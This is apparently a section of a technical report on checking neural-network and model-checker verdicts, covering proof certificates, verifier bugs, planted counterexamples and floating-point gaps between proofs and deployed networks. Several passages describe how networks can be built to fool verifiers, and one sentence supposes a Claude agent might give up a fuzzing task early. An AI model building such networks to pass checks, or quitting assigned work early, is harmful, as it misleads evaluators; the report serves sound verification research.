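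ReLU itself is not linear, but each of its two cases is: on (input at least 0) and off (input at most 0). For the network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + 0.5 and the property that y is positive, the opposite of the property is y ≤ 0, and the two neurons give four branches:

| First neuron | Second neuron | y ≤ 0 becomes | Constraint to add | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 0.5 ≤ 0 | none | 0 ≤ −0.5 |
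| on | off | x + 0.5 ≤ 0 | −x ≤ 0 | 0 ≤ −0.5 |
| off | on | −x + 0.5 ≤ 0 | x ≤ 0 | 0 ≤ −0.5 |
| off | off | 0.5 ≤ 0 | none | 0 ≤ −0.5 |

The whole proof is a tree. Each fork splits on one neuron, and each branch ends in its own Farkas certificate. The checker must also confirm that every fork covers both cases, because a counterexample could lie in a missing branch.

Verifiers keep the tree small by deriving *lemmas*, which are tighter bounds on individual neurons. For example, if the output of a ReLU is at most 5, its input is also at most 5. If a lemma shows that a neuron is always on or always off, the tree needs no fork for it. Every lemma needs its own proof, which becomes part of the certificate.

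The proof for the cart needs two trees, because the network could violate the bound on either side. One tree rules out g(x) > 0.9 and the other rules out g(x) < −0.9, both for x between −1 and 1. This works directly only if the environment model f is piecewise linear. If f is curved, the verifier must first bound it above and below with linear functions, and the certificate must include a proof that those bounds hold.

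### Proof size and minimisation

Proofs for real networks are long. Isac and colleagues measured their length using the proof-producing version of Marabou, a network verifier, and then tested ways to shorten them. The table gives averages over the queries that every version of the tool solved. A "vector" is one set of multipliers, for either a lemma or the end of a branch.

| Networks | Vectors before | Vectors after | Checking time before (s) | Checking time after (s) | Change in verification time |
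|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 | 52,890 | 66.4 | 7.8 | +11% |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 163,592 | 51,284 | 13.8 | 2.6 | +7% |
| Handwritten digits | 49,202 | 8,820 | 1,633 | 266 | +24% |
| Wine types | 55,343 | 34,853 | 2.7 | 1.9 | −2% |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 | 8,017 | 0.32 | 0.11 | +5% |
| Sentences | 55,067 | 10,119 | 5.9 | 1.0 | +2% |

Most of the saving comes from deleting lemmas that the proof never uses. A verifier derives lemmas before it is clear which ones will help. Once the verifier reaches a contradiction, the method works backwards. It finds the bounds that appear in the final sum, keeps the lemmas that produced them, and repeats the search for each of those lemmas.

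A second step removes lemmas that the proof uses but does not need. Suppose the final sum is 0 ≤ −2, and without one of the lemmas it would be 0 ≤ −1. This is still a contradiction, so the lemma can be removed. The method tries to remove the least important lemmas first. In the example network with output a + 2b, Marabou's method derives two lemmas about the neurons, and the two steps together remove both.

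Shorter proofs also let the verifier finish more queries. With 16 GB of memory, the original version ran out of memory on 57 of 180 ACAS Xu queries and proved 82 properties. With only the first step added, the verifier never ran out of memory and proved 107, although 29 queries reached the five-hour time limit. With both steps, it proved 104. On the wine networks, where proofs shrank least, the extra bookkeeping slightly outweighed the savings, and the number of proved properties fell from 163 to 162.

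Checking a proof can take longer than finding it. For the digit classifier, checking an original proof took 1,633 seconds on average, while finding it took 1,278. Minimising the proofs changed this, but an evaluator should still plan for the checking time.

These experiments are also limited as evidence of independence because they used Marabou's own checker, so the same team's code produced and checked the proofs. A separate, formally verified checker exists for Marabou's proofs, but Isac and colleagues leave support for the lemmas to future work. On one ACAS Xu query, Marabou either produced a proof that failed the check or ran out of memory. Isac and colleagues suspect that rounding makes it unstable on that query. Without a certificate to check, a user might have accepted the answer whose proof failed.

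Network size remains the main obstacle. The digit classifier has seven layers of 250 neurons, which is tiny compared with the largest networks in the 2026 verification contest. Marabou's proofs also do not cover the straight-line bounds that the fastest verifiers use. Supporting these bounds would require a proof for every pair of lines, which Isac and colleagues expect to be harder.

### Proofs through a smaller network

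In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) propose proving the property for a smaller, *abstract* network instead of the original. The certificate then combines a proof that the abstract network has the property with a proof that the abstract network covers everything the original can do, so the property must also hold for the original.

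To build the abstract network, the method merges neurons with similar ranges of output. Suppose two neurons always produce values between 0.4 and 0.5, and the next neuron multiplies them by 2 and 3. Together they contribute between 2.0 and 2.5. The abstract network drops both neurons and adds this range to the next neuron's input. The abstract network's output is therefore also a range, which always contains the original network's output.

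The procedure first runs an ordinary verifier on the abstract network, without producing proofs. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the procedure replays it on the original network. If the counterexample also holds there, the search ends. Otherwise, the abstract network was too coarse, so the procedure restores some detail and tries again. It produces the two proofs only after a "holds" verdict, so it doesn't spend time on proofs for failed attempts.

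Elboher and colleagues describe this as work in progress. They expect smaller proofs because the networks are smaller, but they have not measured the reduction. The second part of the certificate also adds some length.

### Wrong probabilities from model checkers

A verdict about an MDP depends on a probability calculated by a program called a *probabilistic model checker*. The usual method these programs use can stop too early and return the wrong number.

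Suppose that at each step, a system in state s fails with probability 0.1, stays in s with probability 0.5 and succeeds with probability 0.4. Let p be the probability that it eventually fails. It can fail at once, or stay and fail later, so p = 0.1 + 0.5p, which gives p = 0.2.

With millions of states, solving all the equations exactly takes too long, so model checkers approximate the answer. *Value iteration* starts with p = 0 and repeatedly puts the latest guess into the right-hand side of the equation. This gives 0.1, 0.15, 0.175, 0.1875 and 0.19375. The last change is about 0.006, so a program that stops when changes fall below 0.01 reports about 0.194, which is below the true value of 0.2. If the requirement is a failure probability of at most 0.195, the system wrongly passes.

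The error can be much larger when the system changes slowly. Suppose that at each step the system fails with probability 0.002, stays in its current state with probability 0.99 and succeeds with probability 0.008. The true probability of eventually failing is still 0.2, but the program's first estimate after its initial zero is 0.002. This change is below 0.01, so the program stops and reports 0.002, which is a hundred times too low.

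Hartmanns writes in *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2021) that model checkers used this kind of stopping rule for roughly a decade. In 2014, Haddad and Monmege showed that the rule does not keep the error below the chosen threshold. They proposed *interval iteration*, which runs a second sequence downwards from 1 and stops when the two sequences are close enough. In the first example, the lower sequence is at about 0.198 after seven steps and the upper one is at about 0.206, and the true value must lie between them.

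Interval iteration is sound in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make its results wrong. Hartmanns tested a small model in which the true probability is 0.5 plus 10⁻¹⁸ and the property is that it is at most 0.5. The property is false, but the usual 64-bit number format rounds the probability to 0.5. Storm, a leading model checker, wrongly reported that the property holds, even when Hartmanns selected a sound method. The model checker mcsta made the same error with interval iteration. A third model checker, PRISM, was wrong in its default settings, and with interval iteration its answer depended on the requested precision. PRISM and Storm were correct when they used exact fractions, which are practical only for fairly small models.

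The example shows that a "sound" setting can still produce a wrong verdict. An excess of 10⁻¹⁸ would not matter to a warehouse operator, but Hartmanns notes that tiny differences in a model can change its long-run behaviour a great deal. His remedy is directed rounding, in which the processor rounds every step of the lower sequence down and every step of the upper sequence up, so the true value stays between them.

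### Fixed point certificates for MDPs

A reader can check a reported probability without repeating the calculation. If the claim is that the system in the first example fails with probability at most x, the reader substitutes x into the right-hand side of the equation. The claim is true if the result is no larger than x.

For x = 0.21, the result is 0.1 + 0.5 · 0.21 = 0.205, which is below 0.21, so the bound passes. For x = 0.19, the result is 0.195, which is above 0.19, so the check rejects it. The check also rejects the value 0.19375 from value iteration, because the result is about 0.197.

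The check works because a larger number on the right-hand side never gives a smaller result. Value iteration starts at 0, which is at most x, so its next value is at most the result for x, which is at most x. The same reasoning applies to every later value, so the sequence never rises above x. Since the sequence converges to the true probability, that probability is also at most x.

*Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann et al., 2025) extends this idea to all finite MDPs. The certificate has one number for each state, and the checker compares it with the numbers of the possible next states. If the system can choose between actions, an upper bound on the worst case must pass this check for every action.

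A requirement might set a lower bound, such as that the cart reaches its charging station with probability at least 0.9. Simply reversing the check would accept false lower bounds. If the cart is stuck in a state forever, the equation for that state is p = p, so 0.9 passes although the true probability is 0. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore add a second number for each state, which limits how many steps away the target can be. This number must be at least one more than the smallest such number among the next states. A stuck cart's only next state is its current one, so the state's number would have to be larger than itself. No finite number satisfies this, so the certificate cannot assign that state a positive lower bound.

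The check can reject a certificate even when its bounds are true. Suppose another state t always leads to s, so that both have a true failure probability of 0.2. The bounds 0.3 for s and 0.25 for t are both true, but the check at t rejects them because 0.3 exceeds 0.25. The right response is to compute a better certificate and to treat the result as "unknown" until one passes.

Chatterjee and colleagues proved in Isabelle that every bound with a valid certificate is true. Isabelle is a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a proof against a small set of logical rules. The researchers then used Isabelle to generate a checker that works in exact fractions, and extended Storm to produce the certificates.

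The tests used the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set, a standard collection of models, and 71 models from other sources. At least one of two methods produced a valid certificate for 396 of 447 instances within 15 minutes and 16 GB of memory. One method uses exact fractions throughout and typically took at most twice as long to produce a certificate as an ordinary run. The other, interval iteration with rounded numbers, typically took 1.5 to 4 times as long as an ordinary run. Neither method was better on every model.

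Ordinary interval iteration produced many invalid certificates, probably because of rounding. Directed rounding helped, as did mixing a small part of the old value into each new one to keep the sequence moving clearly in one direction, and using both worked best.

Chatterjee and colleagues aimed to certify the benchmark set's reference results, which developers use to test their tools. They do not report that any of these results was wrong, but the checks exposed bugs in the new code they were writing for Storm.

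With the exact method, producing a certificate and running the verified checker took roughly twice as long as a plain run, and some models that finished in a plain run ran out of time or memory. The checker usually needed less than 30 seconds for models with up to about a million states, and spent much of that time reading the files. Producing certificates limits model size more than checking them does, since it usually timed out above ten million states.

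The alternative is to verify the model checker itself. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, proved interval iteration correct in Isabelle and derived fast low-level code from the proof, including directed rounding. The code is built into mcsta and is about as fast as other leading tools. They also report that the published description of another sound method left out a detail and that the mistake shows up on only one of 78 benchmark models, which is a good reason not to rely on proofs that only people have read.

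A verified program needs no certificate for each answer, but developers have to extend the proof whenever they improve the code. Certificates work with any program, including one whose code is secret, so they are more practical for someone who receives a verdict from another company.

### Witnesses in software verification

Software verification has used a similar system on a large scale. In the field's annual competition, a verifier that answers "true" or "false" usually has to supply a *witness*, which a separate program called a validator tries to confirm. A witness for "false" describes how to reach the error, while one for "true" typically lists invariants, which are facts that hold whenever the program reaches a certain point.

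Beyer and Strejček describe the latest round in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*. Validators analysed 229,118 witnesses that verifiers produced for C programs. A correct "true" earns two points if a validator confirms its witness, or if the category does not require one. A wrong "true" loses 32 points. The organisers also cut the validation time for these witnesses from 15 minutes to 5, to encourage witnesses that are much easier to check than the original problem. Verifiers still have 15 minutes.

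Witnesses are weaker evidence than the certificates described above. A Farkas certificate contains every step, and its checker only has to multiply, add and compare. A software witness can leave gaps that the validator must fill with its own reasoning, so validators are complex programs, several of which also compete as verifiers, and they can be wrong. For most witnesses, nobody knows the right answer in advance, so the competition scores the validators by a vote. It accepts a result as correct if at least two validators returned a result and at least 75% of those results agree.

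The competition also does not support witnesses for "true" answers about memory safety or data races, or about whether programs with arrays or floating-point numbers can reach an error. In those categories, a "true" answer counts as correct if it matches the expected result, with no independent check of the reasoning. An evaluator who hears that a tool's answers are "validated" should ask whether that includes its proofs or only the errors it found.

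### Specification, model and encoding

Certificates shrink the *trusted base*, which is everything that must be correct for the proof to count. A much smaller checker replaces the verifier. The trusted base still includes the specification, the environment model, and the encoding, which translates both of these and the network into constraints.

An error in the encoding can produce a valid certificate for the wrong statement. If an engineer encodes only g(x) > 0.9 for the cart and forgets g(x) < −0.9, the checker will accept a correct proof that covers only one edge of the lane. The same can happen if the verifier loads an old version of the weights. A checker that builds the constraints itself from the exported network and the written specification is safer than one that accepts the verifier's list. Even the Isabelle-verified checker depends on unverified code, because Chatterjee and colleagues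 did not verify the programs that read the files or turn a model description into an MDP.

The checker also cannot detect a wrong model. If the real system in state s fails with probability 0.15 at each step, stays in s with probability 0.5 and succeeds with probability 0.35, its probability of eventually failing is 0.3. The certificate for 0.21 is still valid for the model, but the model does not match the real system. Network certificates also treat the network as an exact mathematical function, although the computer that runs it rounds the results of its calculations.

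Certificates can, however, help find one kind of specification error. In the ACAS Xu example with the heading in degrees, the constraints "at least 177.6" and "at most π" contradict each other, and adding them gives 0 ≤ −174.5. This is a valid Farkas certificate, but every constraint that describes the network has a multiplier of zero, which suggests that the property is vacuous. A reviewer who sees this should recheck the specification.

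## How often verifiers and verified software have been wrong

Many "holds" verdicts come without a certificate, especially for large networks. An evaluator then has to judge the verdict partly by the tool's track record. The evidence on this is useful, but more of it concerns where errors occur than how often.

### Hard cases have no answer key

Replaying a verifier's counterexample shows whether a "violated" result is wrong. A wrong "holds" result is discovered only if someone finds a counterexample, and in the hardest cases nobody does. If one verifier returns "holds" while all the others run out of time, it may be the best verifier, or it may have a bug.

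In the 2023 network verification contest, the team behind α,β-CROWN contributed a set of problems about vision transformers, a type of image-recognition network. No entrant found a counterexample to any of them, and Marabou returned "holds" on all of them. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) report in *SoundnessBench* that these answers were unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver.

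The contest's scoring doesn't solve the problem, because the organisers generally don't know the right answer in advance. Kaulen and colleagues explain that when tools disagreed in 2025, a "violated" answer counted as correct only if the organisers could run the tool's counterexample through the network and see the property fail. A tool that wrongly answers "holds" therefore loses 150 points if a rival finds a valid counterexample, and gains 10 points if nobody does.

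If a rival finds a counterexample with probability q, a tool that guesses "holds" scores 10(1 − q) − 150q on average, which is positive when q is below 1/16, or about 6%. The penalty strongly discourages guessing on easy problems, where counterexamples turn up quickly, but not on the hardest ones. An honest team with an unnoticed bug benefits in the same way.

Some "holds" answers, such as SobolBox's, are also weaker by design. NNV, which came fifth in 2025, has a statistical method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. Anyone who cites a contest result as evidence should therefore find out which method produced it.

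### Planted counterexamples

One way to get an answer key is to build networks that are known to break the property, but only where a search is unlikely to look. This can be done by hand with three neurons:

s(x) = ReLU(x − 0.3) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.301) + ReLU(x − 0.302)

y = 0.5 − 1000·s(x)

The function s is zero everywhere except near x = 0.301, where it rises to a peak of 0.001. The output y is 0.5 almost everywhere, but falls to −0.5 at the peak. The property that y is positive for every x in [−1, 1] fails only between 0.3005 and 0.3015, which is 1/2,000 of the range. A search that tries 1,000 random inputs misses this interval about 61% of the time. Following the gradient does not help, because y is flat on both sides of the peak. A sound verifier can return only "violated" or "unknown" for this property.

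Zhou and colleagues used training to produce less obvious examples. Their benchmark contains 26 small networks of nine designs, which take 10, 25 or 75 numbers as input. Each property is local robustness around a given input. For each network, they chose ten inputs with a planted counterexample nearby and ten without, so that developers could not assume every property was false. They placed each counterexample close to a corner of the allowed region, which has about 4 × 10²² corners when there are 75 dimensions.

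The training has two conflicting goals. The network must give the wrong label at the planted point but the right label at any point tested by an attack (an automated search for counterexamples). Zhou and colleagues found that a confident error is easier to find, so their training stops increasing the wrong label's lead once it reaches 0.01. They also saved the points from up to 300 earlier rounds of attacks, because a network trained only on the latest attack tends to lose what it learned from earlier ones. In tests on four networks, no counterexample stayed hidden without these saved points.

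They then attacked the finished networks much harder, with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each and a second set of attack methods. These attacks failed to find 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples, and the test used those 206. The table converts the published percentages into counts.

| Verifier | False "holds" | Hidden counterexamples | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on neurons | 10 | 206 | average pooling |
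| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | 7 | 206 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on neurons | 10 | 206 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | 4 | 206 | average pooling |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | 206 | tanh, vision transformers |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | 186 | none |
| PyRAT | 0 | 186 | none |

The last two verifiers do not support vision transformers, so they were tested on 20 fewer cases. Their clean records are also less impressive than they look, because neither verifier proved any property for the ordinary inputs of the average-pooling networks, which left few chances to be wrong there. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT claimed to prove at least 70% of the same properties. Similarly, the 2023 version of Marabou claimed to prove every property for the ordinary inputs of the vision transformers, while α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT proved none. An evaluator should be suspicious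 when one tool succeeds on nearly all the problems that other tools fail to solve.

A verifier can pass this benchmark and still have serious bugs. Zhou and colleagues modified α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to discard a random share of the pieces that branch-and-bound creates. On the four networks tested, no false "holds" appeared until the share reached 38% to 45%, so a verifier that discarded a third of its pieces would probably have passed. The likely reason is that each split creates two pieces, so if the verifier discards fewer than half, the number remaining tends to grow and the verdict stays "unknown" until time runs out.

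The benchmark also covers only certain designs, so it is worth planting a counterexample in a network like the one being evaluated. For the warehouse cart, an engineer could add three neurons like those above to a copy of the network, so that the copy steers the cart out of the lane at offsets near 0.301. If the verifier returns "holds" for this copy, nobody should rely on its verdict for the original.

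### Two verifiers with the same bug

The false verdicts of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT had the same cause. An average-pooling layer slides a window over its input and outputs the average of the numbers in each window. Its two settings are the size of the window and the *stride*, which is how far the window moves each time. With four inputs a, b, c and d, a window of size two and a stride of one, the layer outputs (a + b)/2, (b + c)/2 and (c + d)/2. With a stride of two, it outputs only the first and last of these.

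Both verifiers compute bounds with the software library auto_LiRPA, which treated the stride as always equal to the window size. When the two differed, the library produced unsound bounds without warning. Zhou and colleagues sent their test cases to the library's developers, who fixed the bug, and both verifiers now include the fix.

An evaluator who had checked α,β-CROWN's answer with NeuralSAT would have been reassured by two "holds" verdicts, although both came from the same faulty code. An evaluator could easily choose this pair, since the tools came first and second in the 2025 contest. Both also use Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, for some of their calculations. Marabou's developers suspect that its false verdicts arose in its own connection to Gurobi, but nobody has found the exact cause.

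Solvers like Gurobi also use rounded arithmetic, which can erase a small number next to a much larger one, as it erased 10⁻¹⁸ next to 0.5 in Hartmanns's test of model checkers. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori and colleagues exploited this effect against MIPVerify, a verifier that is complete in theory. They built networks with both very large and very small weights, so that rounding removed the part of the computation that changes the answer. MIPVerify then reported that the networks were robust when they were not. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such weights, but a dishonest supplier could build them in to pass a check.

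A second verifier provides better evidence if it uses a different method, library and solver from the first. For a ReLU network, nnenum is a reasonable second verifier alongside α,β-CROWN, because it computes ranges in its own way and can run with GLPK, a free solver. The same applies to proof assistants, which check each step of a proof with a program called a kernel. Lean (2026), the project behind one such assistant, points out that disagreement between independent kernels reveals bugs that neither would expose alone.

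### Errors outside the proof

Conventional software has a longer record of proofs than neural networks. That record matters here because neural networks run inside conventional software, and because some AI components are programs that an AI model wrote.

CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that its main translation steps preserve the meaning of a program. In a 2011 study, Yang and colleagues tested C compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and checked whether the results differed. They found more than 325 previously unknown bugs across the compilers, including some in the unproved parts of CompCert. After CompCert's developers fixed these, Yang and colleagues tested it for about six years of processor time and found no further case in which it translated a program wrongly.

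Fonseca and colleagues (2017) reviewed and tested three distributed systems (programs that run across several computers) that had machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs, none in the protocols that the proofs mainly covered. Eleven were in the code that connects the verified part to the operating system and the network, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. Some of these bugs crashed servers or gave clients wrong results.

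Ten AI agents recently wrote and verified lean-zip, a file compression library, in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. One of the library's main theorems states that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompressing the result gives back the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the library by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation because the Claude agent running the test might have given up early if it had known about the proofs. Sixteen fuzzers then ran the library 105,823,818 times over about 19 hours.

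They found no memory errors in the verified code, but they did find two bugs elsewhere. One was in the code that reads ZIP archives, about which no theorems had been proved. That code uses the file size stated in an archive without checking it, so a 156-byte archive with a stated file size of several exabytes makes the program run out of memory and crash.

The other bug is in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes, but this sum overflows if n is close to 2⁶⁴, the limit of a 64-bit number. For n = 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wraps around to 23, and the program then tries to read an enormous amount of data into 23 bytes. This bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to then, so no proof about lean-zip alone could have ruled it out.

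The clean result for the verified code is good evidence of memory safety but weaker evidence for the theorem. These fuzzers look for crashes and memory errors, not for files that decompress to the wrong contents. Lean's design also prevents most memory errors, even in unverified programs.

### When a proof runs compiled code

A Lean function has a logical definition, which proofs refer to, and compiled code, which the computer runs. The two should always agree, but Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a function for which they did not. The function extracts part of a string. For a request for one byte at an extremely large position, the logical definition returns an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole original string.

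Proofs normally use only the logical definition, so the mismatch would not affect them. But Lean also has a shortcut called native_decide, which runs compiled code and accepts the answer as a fact. Trail of Bits, a security company, used both methods on the same slice and got proofs that it was empty and that it was not. Anything follows from a contradiction, so with a few more lines they "proved" Fermat's Last Theorem. The bug affected all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1, and the developers fixed the mismatch five days after the report.

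The kernel was not at fault, because the shortcut made it accept the compiler's result unchecked. Lean can list the assumptions behind any theorem, and the list for this one included an extra entry from native_decide. An evaluator should ask for that list. The list for Anthropic's much longer proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contains only Lean's three standard axioms, and the proof also passed a check by a second, independent kernel.

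### Proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents the largest recent set of software proofs, which Anthropic produced with the company Theorem. The work started from tests in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source libraries. Each test feeds arbitrary data into one entry point of a library and checks for crashes. Claude turned such tests into theorems that cover every input below a certain size, rather than only the inputs a fuzzer tries.

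According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points in 123 libraries and show that, for any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. The kernel of Rocq, another proof assistant, checked the proofs. They apply to code compiled for RISC-V processors and to a model in which the program runs on Linux as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory. Compiling the same library for an ordinary laptop produces different machine code, which the proofs do not cover.

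The theorems also do little to show that the output is right. An image library that turned every photograph black would satisfy them as long as it never crashed. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language report, adds that the guarantee excludes problems caused by multiple threads, code loaded while the program runs, and faulty hardware.

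Even so, OpenNET reports that the proofs led Claude to find and fix hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. The bugs were in the original libraries, so finding them counts in favour of verification.

In a related experiment, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that it follows a formal description of Python's behaviour. The researchers compared it with CPython, the standard interpreter, on more than 1.7 million random programs. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the roughly 850 mismatches were known edge cases. If the proof is right, the mismatches must come mainly from the formal description, so such comparisons are a good way to test a specification.

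In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used AI agents to audit CLEVER, a set of programming tasks with formal specifications in Lean. They judged 80 of the 161 reference specifications arguably wrong, although CLEVER's developers had accepted all of them.

### Where the faults were

The table sorts these faults by location. A verifier that gives no certificate is, strictly speaking, part of the trusted base, but it has its own category here because an evaluator can often replace it or check its work.

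| Fault | Location | Would a checked certificate expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds for average pooling | verifier | yes |
| Marabou's false verdicts | verifier | yes |
| Rounding in MIPVerify's solver | verifier | yes, with exact arithmetic |
| Two bugs in tools for distributed systems | verifier | probably |
| Three errors in distributed systems | specification | no |
| Disputed entries in CLEVER | specification | no |
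| Differences between the new interpreter and CPython | specification, most likely | no |
| CompCert's early bugs | unverified part | no |
| Eleven connection bugs in distributed systems | unverified part | no |
| lean-zip's archive reader | unverified part | no |
| Memory allocation in Lean | trusted base | no |
| Text slicing in Lean | trusted base | yes, if the checker runs no compiled code |

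For neural networks, all the known faults in this list are in the verifier, where certificates help most. For conventional software, most are in the specification or in code that the proof never covered. Part of this difference comes from where people looked for faults. SoundnessBench tests only verifiers, so it could not have found a bad specification or a bug in the program that runs the network. Conventional proofs have also relied on small, well-tested kernels for decades, while network verifiers are large programs that change every year.

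### What the counts say about error rates

None of these studies gives a general error rate. α,β-CROWN returned a false "holds" on 10 of 206 cases with planted counterexamples, or about 5%, but all ten came from one bug in one type of layer. No verifier returned a false "holds" on the 137 cases that used convolutional or fully connected networks with ReLU neurons and no pooling. If those 137 cases were a random sample of false properties, the error rate would be below about 2.2% with 95% confidence. But they use small artificial networks that the researchers designed to be difficult, so the figure doesn't carry over to a real controller.

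SoundnessBench measures how often a verifier returns "holds" when the property is false. Evaluators also need to know how often a "holds" verdict is wrong, which depends on the share of submitted properties that are false. Suppose a verifier wrongly passes 5% of false properties and proves half of the true ones. If 100 of 1,000 properties are false, it returns 5 wrong and 450 right "holds" verdicts, so about 1% are wrong. If 500 are false, it returns 25 wrong and 250 right ones, so about 9% are wrong. A synthesis loop that submits many bad candidates before a good one is closer to the second case.

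A large number of test runs can also be misleading. The overflow in Lean's runtime occurs for only 24 of the roughly 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible 64-bit values. If the fuzzers had picked sizes at random, 105 million runs would almost certainly have missed it. Extreme values are obvious to try, so the choice of inputs mattered far more than their number.

The software cases also come from people who looked for bugs and published what they found, and nobody has counted the verified programs that weren't searched this way. Anthropic's 123 libraries are the opposite kind of selection, because they are the ones whose proofs succeeded, in some cases after Claude repaired the code. The company is also publishing specifications for targets it could not prove.

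Published errors are most useful for checking a specific verdict. For example, a "holds" verdict is suspect if the network has average pooling with a stride that differs from the window size and the verifier used a version of auto_LiRPA from before the fix. To check for such errors, an evaluator needs the version numbers of the verifier, its libraries and its solver, and a list of the network's layer types.

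## Whether the proof covers the network that actually runs

Even a bug-free verifier can return "holds" for a property that the deployed network violates. The proof is about a function on the real numbers, but the network runs as a program that stores each value in a limited number of bits and rounds the result of almost every operation. Cordeiro and colleagues call this difference the *implementation gap*, and note that most papers on network verification implicitly assume that a guarantee about the function extends to the program.

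The network that runs can differ from the one in the proof for two main reasons. Computers round numbers during the calculation, in ways that can vary between machines, and engineers deliberately round the weights to make the network smaller and faster. The proof may still cover the running network if an evaluator can bound the resulting error and the proof's margin is larger than that bound.

### The order of additions

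Double precision, the usual 64-bit number format, keeps 53 binary digits. It can represent 2⁵³ exactly but not 2⁵³ + 1, which it rounds back to 2⁵³. The result of adding 2⁵³, 1 and −2⁵³ therefore depends on the order:

(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ = 0

2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

The correct answer is 1. Most machine learning libraries default to a 32-bit format, which keeps only 24 binary digits, so the same error occurs at 2²⁴, about 17 million.

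Each neuron adds up many products, so its output also depends on the order of addition. Parallel hardware splits a long sum into parts and may combine them in a different order from one run to the next. Cordeiro and colleagues write that results can also differ because some libraries choose between several algorithms for the same layer depending on the workload, and some merge neighbouring layers to save time. ONNX, the standard file format for exchanging networks, doesn't record the order of operations, so the file a verifier reads does not fully determine what the program will compute.

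### Sound for the function but not for the program

Szász and colleagues distinguish two versions of soundness. A verifier has *theoretical soundness* if its bounds always contain the exact real-valued output, even though the verifier calculates with rounded numbers. It has *practical soundness* if its bounds contain every output the deployed program can produce, including any variation between runs. They prove that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness for interval arithmetic and related methods.

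For example, suppose a network outputs the sum above, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, and the property is that the output is at least 0.5. A verifier might use interval arithmetic with directed rounding, as Hartmanns did for model checkers. If it subtracts 2⁵³ from 2⁵³ first, it gets exactly 0, and adding 1 gives the range [1, 1]. It correctly concludes that the property holds for the mathematical function. But if the program that runs adds 1 to 2⁵³ first, the 1 is lost to rounding, so the program outputs 0 and violates the property.

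If the verifier had added the numbers in the same order as the program, its range would have been [0, 2], which contains the program's output, and the verdict would have been "unknown". But this works only if someone knows the program's order and it never changes. Trying every order is impractical, because there are more than 34 million ways to add even ten numbers two at a time. Szász and colleagues argue that this makes practical soundness much harder to compute.

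They also showed that people can build networks that behave differently in different environments, for example when the order or precision of the arithmetic changes. They tried such networks on several well-known verifiers and misled all of them.

A tool's claim to be "sound for floating point" can mean either that the tool controls the rounding in its own calculations or that its bounds cover the rounding in the deployed network. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV among the verifiers that assume real arithmetic both for their own calculations and for the deployed network.

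### From rare images to hostile suppliers

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested five implementations of the same type of image-processing layer, two on ordinary processors and three on graphics processors. They changed the brightness of an image until MIPVerify only just judged the network robust around it, then searched the allowed region for an image that a particular implementation classified differently. For each implementation, they found pairs of images that contradicted the verifier's result.

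Two observations explain their success. Changing a single pixel by up to a millionth made the network's scores fluctuate irregularly, even though every ReLU neuron stayed on the same side of zero, so the fluctuations came from rounding alone. The five implementations also had different rounding errors, so each needed its own search. Testing a network on a laptop may therefore miss a failure that occurs on the deployed hardware.

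Images like these are rare in ordinary use. Murray looked for them with a certifier that is itself formally verified and works in exact fractions. The certifier uses a *Lipschitz constant*, a limit on how fast the network's scores can change as the input changes. It deliberately overestimates this limit, but the extra caution does not absorb rounding errors. Murray found false certificates for all three image classifiers tested, but only for regions with a radius between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. In practice, these classifiers use radii between 0.141 and 0.3, and at those radii the search found no false certificate for any ordinary test image.

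The results changed when Murray altered the weights to make rounding errors about a million times larger, a change that a certifier assuming real arithmetic could barely detect. The altered classifier for handwritten digits still labelled 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before. The certifier approved 9,549 test images, and a search found false certificates for 24 of them at the usual radius. For the classifier of small photographs, the search found 370 false certificates, or 7.9%. The true counts could be higher because the search can miss failures.

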